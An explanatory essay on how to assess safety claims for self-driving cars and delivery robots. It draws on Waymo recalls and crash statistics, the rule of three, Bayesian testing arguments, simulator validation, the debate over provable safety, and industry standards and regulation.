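The two possible errors call for different safeguards. If the planner treats closed lanes as a penalty, it will drive through the cones whenever that reduces the penalty for another hazard by more than the penalty for entering the closed lane. A hard constraint would prevent this, but it would also forbid crossing the cones to avoid a stopped lorry. Neither a penalty nor a constraint helps if the software doesn't recognize the closure. A check against a list of planned closures might have worked in the Phoenix events, because it doesn't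 depend on the car reading the signs. The path-checking layer would need its own way of detecting cones that appear without notice, or it could approve the same wrong path as the planner. These are inferences, since the filing doesn't describe how the software weighs hazards.

Closed-lane incidents continued after the June update. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the filing for a new recall in November lists eight between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries. A Waymo car also briefly drove onto the shoulder to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock. California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and the company then stopped freeway trips nationwide while it worked on another remedy.

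Rivers puts the November recall at 4,488 vehicles. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* cites a report that gives 3,871, the same number as in June. A second recall on the same day concerned cars that didn't stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Waymo had fixed that problem with new software before it filed the recall.

The June filing lists 13 events over 38 days, and the November filing lists 11 over 40 days. These counts show that the update left a fault serious enough for Waymo to withdraw the service. We can't tell from them whether the update reduced the rate of incidents, because neither the June filing nor the November press reports give the distance the cars drove on freeways in each period.

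NHTSA is examining another Waymo remedy for the same reason. In December 2025, Waymo recalled software that let cars stop for a school bus and then drive on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo had finished installing the corrected software on 17 November. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles because most of the reported incidents had happened after that date, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. An effective fix should have left few incidents to report, although a larger fleet and closer attention could explain part of the increase.

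## Judging a claim that a planner is safe

Recalls and crash reports reveal a wrong assumption only after a machine has acted on it. A regulator, insurer or customer deciding whether to approve a planner before it is used must look for weak assumptions in the developer's documents.

In an invented example, a company that sells pavement delivery robots advertises a planner that is "mathematically proven to avoid pedestrians with 99% reliability". The technical documents describe a tube planner with a conformal error bound. The robot drives at up to 1.5 m/s, plans three seconds ahead in 30 steps and replans ten times a second. The bound comes from 20,000 prediction errors recorded on a university campus in July and August.

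### A procedure for reviewing the claim

A reviewer can work through the documents in five steps:

1. Write down exactly what the proof guarantees, with its probability and the length of time it covers.
2. List every assumption, including those the developer doesn't state.
3. For each assumption, ask what evidence supports it, and under which conditions and over what period the developer collected that evidence.
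4. Ask what the machine does if the assumption fails, and whether it would detect the failure in time.
5. Check that the software on the machine is the software the proof describes.

Step 1 shows that the company's theorem guarantees less than the brochure claims. The theorem gives the robot at least a 99% probability of staying inside its tube for all 30 steps of one plan, but a plan lasts three seconds and a delivery takes much longer. Each step has a permitted failure rate of 1/3,000. As the robot replans, these rates add up, and after five minutes they reach 100%, so the theorem no longer guarantees anything. The theorem also covers only the robot's own path. Avoiding people depends on further assumptions, which steps 2 to 4 identify.

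| Assumption | Evidence | Conditions not covered | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model errors resemble the recorded ones | 20,000 errors | rain, slopes, heavy loads | robot may leave the tube before a monitor reacts |
| Pedestrians move at 2 m/s or less | study of walking speeds | runners, cyclists | robot brakes too late |
| Cameras detect every pedestrian | 5,000 labelled images | darkness, glare | planner and fallback both treat the space as empty |
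| Brakes deliver 3 m/s² | tests of new robots | worn or wet brakes | every stop takes longer, including the emergency stop |
| Planning takes less than 0.1 s | logs from the campus | dense crowds | robot continues with its previous plan |

The reviewer can often estimate how much a failure matters. The robot takes 0.7 s to stop from full speed, including a 0.2 s delay, and covers about 0.7 m in that time. To stop before contact, it has to react when a person approaching at 2 m/s is 2.1 m away, or when a runner approaching at 4.6 m/s is 3.9 m away.

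The amount of evidence can also be misleading. At ten errors a second, 20,000 errors could come from 33 minutes of driving, so the reviewer should ask how many separate trips they came from.

Suppose the reviewer finds in step 5 that the engineers retrained the model in September. The calibration errors then come from a model that the robot no longer uses. The software may also leave out a margin that the proof requires, as the planner by Srinivasan and colleagues did.

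After recalibrating and restoring the margin, the company could defend the narrower claim that, on dry, level paths like those on the campus, the robot stays in its planned region during any one three-second plan with at least 99% probability. That may be acceptable for a light robot at walking pace if its failures are mostly harmless bumps, but it wouldn't be for a car.

### Miles without a failure

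The company adds that its robots have driven 10,000 km without hitting anyone. If collisions happen independently at a constant rate r per kilometre, the probability of none in N kilometres is e^(−rN). This falls to 5% when rN is about 3, which gives the *rule of three*: after N kilometres without a collision, the 95% upper bound on the rate is 3/N. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) gives the general form, which replaces 3 with −ln(α) for a confidence of 1 − α.

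The robots could therefore still hit someone every 3,300 km. A fleet of 100 robots that each drive 33 km a day would cover that distance daily. By the same rule, if the cameras missed nobody in 5,000 independent images, they could still miss one pedestrian in about 1,700.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use a similar calculation to argue that nobody can validate a self-driving car by test driving alone. They prove that a system that fails each independent trial with a probability p below 0.1 has at least an e⁻², or 13.5%, chance of passing 1/p trials without a failure. The bound holds because the chance of passing one trial, 1 − p, is at least e^(−2p) in this range. For small p, the chance of passing all 1/p trials is close to e⁻¹, or 37%. An unsafe system will therefore often have the same perfect record as one that never fails.

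"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" puts the human rate at one fatality in 10⁶ hours of driving and assumes that society will demand one in 10⁹ hours from machines. At 30 mph, 10⁹ hours is 30 billion miles. By the paper's own lemma, driving that far is not enough to test the claim, since a car that just meets the target would have one fatality on average over that distance. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a car meets the target takes 90 billion miles without a fatality.

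Waymo's driverless cars had covered 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), and 271.3 million by June 2026, according to Waymo's *Safety Impact*. At the pace between those dates, driving 30 billion miles would take about 150 years. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add that the count starts again whenever a line of the planning code changes.

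Matching human drivers is a much easier target. Americans have about one road death per 100 million miles driven, and *Certified Control* (2021) cites 275 million miles without a death as the distance needed to show a lower rate with 95% confidence.

### The robotaxi crash record

Less severe crashes happen more often, so measuring their rate takes fewer miles. In *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), 6.1 million miles were enough to detect moderate to large differences in minor crashes. Waymo's current figures compare its driverless cars with human drivers on surface streets in the same cities. The crash counts below are calculated from the differences Waymo publishes.

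| Severity | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | about 183 | about 1,024 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | about 80 | about 437 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | about 3 | about 58 |

The differences are far too large to be due to chance, even in the last row. Three crashes are compatible with a long-run average of up to 8.8 over the same distance, which would still be about 85% below the human figure. The count could rise slightly, because Waymo marks a case as unknown until it obtains the police report.

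It isn't clear whether Waymo's cars are involved in fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) found in *Rise of the machines* that human drivers on comparable streets were involved in about one fatal crash every 45 million miles, or about six over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. Waymo had about three serious crashes, but it doesn't list fatal ones separately, so anywhere from none to three could have been fatal. Three would not be significantly fewer than six. Waymo writes that it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on fatal crashes.

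Teoh and colleagues work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group that insurers fund, so their study is also an independent check. Until June 2025, companies had to report even tiny scrapes involving driverless cars, while human drivers leave many crashes unreported. The researchers therefore read the crash descriptions and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million miles up to the end of 2024, they counted 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The driverless cars' rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%.

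Fifty million miles were too few to judge rarer types of crash. Three crashes involved cyclists, which put Waymo's rate at 1.19 times the rate for human drivers, but the interval ran from 0.38 to 3.69. Waymo's longer record has nine injury crashes with cyclists where 65 would be expected.

Insurance data suggest the same conclusion. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* reports that, over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars led to 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers.

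This evidence has limits that matter to a reviewer:

- It combines many software releases, so it doesn't measure the current one separately.
- It excludes freeways, where Waymo's cars drove into closed construction lanes.
- About half of the cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted were empty, which lowers the number of people who could be injured.
- The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers. Teoh and colleagues write that beating it doesn't make a car "safe".

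One operator's safety record also doesn't apply to another. In early data from San Francisco, Waymo crashed less often than the human benchmark and Cruise crashed more often, according to *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024). Other companies publish few or no mileage figures. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the need for these figures by comparing the mix of crash types across all companies, but this doesn't measure how often they crash.

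When there are few events, the choice of benchmark can reverse the result. A report from Hunter College and the group Open Plans put Waymo's rate of serious crashes at 1.5 times that of New York's ride-hail drivers. The newsletter Changing Lanes disputes this and points out that a single incident makes up a third of the report's case. If the case consists of three crashes, as this implies, one fewer would have made the rates equal.

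### Combining a proof with road miles

A proof or other evidence gathered before road testing can reduce the number of test miles needed. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) describes a cautious form of Bayesian inference for this. Before any road tests, the assessor states how confident they are that the car meets its engineering target. The method then uses the least favourable assumption about everything the assessor has not specified.

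Let ε be the target, θ the assessor's confidence that the car meets it, and p the highest acceptable rate. After n miles without a death, the confidence that the true rate is at most p is at least

θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn))

If p is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, ε is one per 10 billion miles and θ is 90%, the result reaches 95% confidence after 69 million miles. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) gives the same figure and compares it with 275 million miles for the method that ignores earlier evidence.

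Almost all of this saving comes from θ. With a θ of 50%, the car would need 273 million miles. The five-step review helps decide which value of θ is justified, and a proof with an untested assumption about the brakes or cameras doesn't justify a θ of 90%.

Zhao and colleagues also extend the method to software updates and new cities. The old record still provides some evidence if the assessor can justify a belief about how the new failure rate relates to the old one. This is less strict than starting again, but it requires showing that the update hasn't made the car worse.

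They advise against basing safety claims on a falling number of *disengagements*, in which a human takes over from the software. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also object to this measure, because a company can keep the number low by testing on easy roads and because near-accidents may not predict the rare, difficult accidents.

### Validating a simulator

Simulated miles are easy to accumulate, and Waymo drives tens of billions of them. Their value depends on how closely the simulator matches reality. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) warns that a simulator more benign than the real world creates false confidence, because failures that would occur on the road never appear in simulation.

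Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that validating the simulator is as hard as validating the car. Suppose engineers have shown that a driving policy π has almost the same accident rate in the simulator as on the road. They then replace it with a policy π′ that, with probability 10⁻⁸, does something odd that confuses human drivers and causes a crash. The simulator may not model that confusion, and the earlier validation could not have revealed the gap because π never behaved this way.

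Waymo considers replayed recordings insufficient because the other cars in them ignore what the tested car does, so it uses simulations in which the other cars respond. This makes it possible to test π′, but the simulated drivers may not respond to an odd manoeuvre as real drivers would.

A second reply is to bound the simulator's error for every state and action instead of for one policy. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) derives such a bound, which holds with a stated probability over the whole state space. The bound also covers any new policy that stays within the same states and actions. This approach works best for a machine's own motion. For traffic, the state would have to include whatever determines how other drivers react, much of which no sensor can measure.

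*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) describes Dejavu, a method that does not rely on the simulator for safety. Dejavu tests each policy trained in simulation before deployment and divides a fixed allowed probability of failure among an unlimited series of updates. For example, 5% could be split into 2.5%, 1.25%, 0.625% and so on, which never adds up to more than 5%. With high probability, every policy ever deployed stays within its safety limit however inaccurate the simulator is, although a poor simulator increases the amount of real data needed.

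This answers the argument about π and π′, but the method still needs real data. For a limit as strict as one death in 10⁹ hours, it would presumably need an impractical amount.

### The dispute over proof

Because of these problems with test miles and simulators, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that self-driving cars need a formal model of safe behaviour, such as RSS. Engineers can check a planner against its rules without driving billions of miles. The sensors still need testing, but they estimate that about 10⁵ hours of recorded driving would be enough if independent systems detect each object. Two systems that each fail once in 31,600 hours would both fail in the same hour only once in 10⁹ hours. This estimate does not hold if the systems share a weakness, such as poor detection in fog.

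David Manheim, an AI risk researcher, cites RSS as a safety property that engineers can prove for a physical machine. He claims only that a car that follows its rules won't cause a crash, and he leaves faults such as worn brakes to ordinary engineering analysis. He thinks an unverified AI system could drive the car if a verified safety filter checked its actions.

Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher at Oregon State University, replies that nobody can prove safety in an open world. Engineers know how to handle the failure rates of brakes and engines, but a perception system would also have to recognize when it sees something unlike its training data, and Dietterich believes that no one can guarantee it will. To detect something new, the system's internal description of the scene must distinguish it from familiar things, and engineers can't test that for objects they haven't thought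 of. The same problem arises in predicting how animals, small children and new kinds of scooter will move.

Other critics object that RSS describes a simplified world, and that the hard part is applying it to real roads, where a car may overestimate its grip. One critic also expects a verified filter to either block so many commands that the car couldn't drive well or allow some that nobody can prove safe.

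Manheim and Dietterich disagree less than they appear to. Manheim accepts that, in general, nobody can prove a system safe in an open world. He adopted Dietterich's term "provable safety modulo assumptions", which means safety proved under a stated list of assumptions. Dietterich would measure progress by how far researchers can shrink that list.

The delivery robot example shows where they still differ. Engineers can test and monitor assumptions like the one about its brakes, but Dietterich thinks that assumptions like the one that its cameras detect every pedestrian will always remain unsettled. Waymo's recalls support his emphasis, since several involved situations that the software misjudged rather than worn or broken parts. But the recalls don't count against proofs of narrower properties, from which a reviewer can at least learn which assumptions to test.

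Dietterich also argues that a proof at the design stage is not enough, because companies have to keep a system safe by investigating near misses and correcting their causes. He thinks the biggest threat is often budget cuts and staff turnover in the teams that do this work. A reviewer should therefore ask who will repeat the calibration next year.

### What standards and regulators ask for

Industry standards require a broader argument than a proof about the planner. Three of them divide the work roughly as follows:

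- ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a broken sensor or a software bug.
- ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when everything works as designed but the design isn't good enough, for example when low sun hides a pedestrian from a camera. Developers have to look for the conditions that trigger such failures, including ones they don't yet know about, and show by analysis and testing that the remaining risk meets a criterion they have justified.
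- UL 4600 covers the whole autonomous vehicle. It asks for a *safety case*, a structured argument in which evidence supports each claim, and for independent assessment and continued monitoring in operation. It sets no required number of test miles and no maximum crash rate.

A conditional guarantee can be one piece of evidence in a safety case, but each of its assumptions is a further claim that needs support. Waymo uses a safety case to decide whether a software release is safe enough, and uses crash statistics to check that decision afterwards.

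In the United States, these standards are largely voluntary. Koopman (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman*, told Congress that the federal vehicle safety standards did not cover the safety of a "computer driver". Koopman, the main author of UL 4600, asked for a rule requiring companies to certify that they follow their own industry's standards. Federal regulators can order recalls and have required crash reports since 2021, but both provide evidence only after cars are on the road.

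Under the European Union's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles, manufacturers must submit their safety analysis and pass an audit of how they manage safety, and the approval authority must test the vehicle, all before it may be sold.

Teoh and colleagues recommend that American companies also be required to report how many miles their cars drive each month, broken down by location and by whether a human was supervising. An outside reviewer could then calculate crash rates for every operator, which is now possible only for Waymo.
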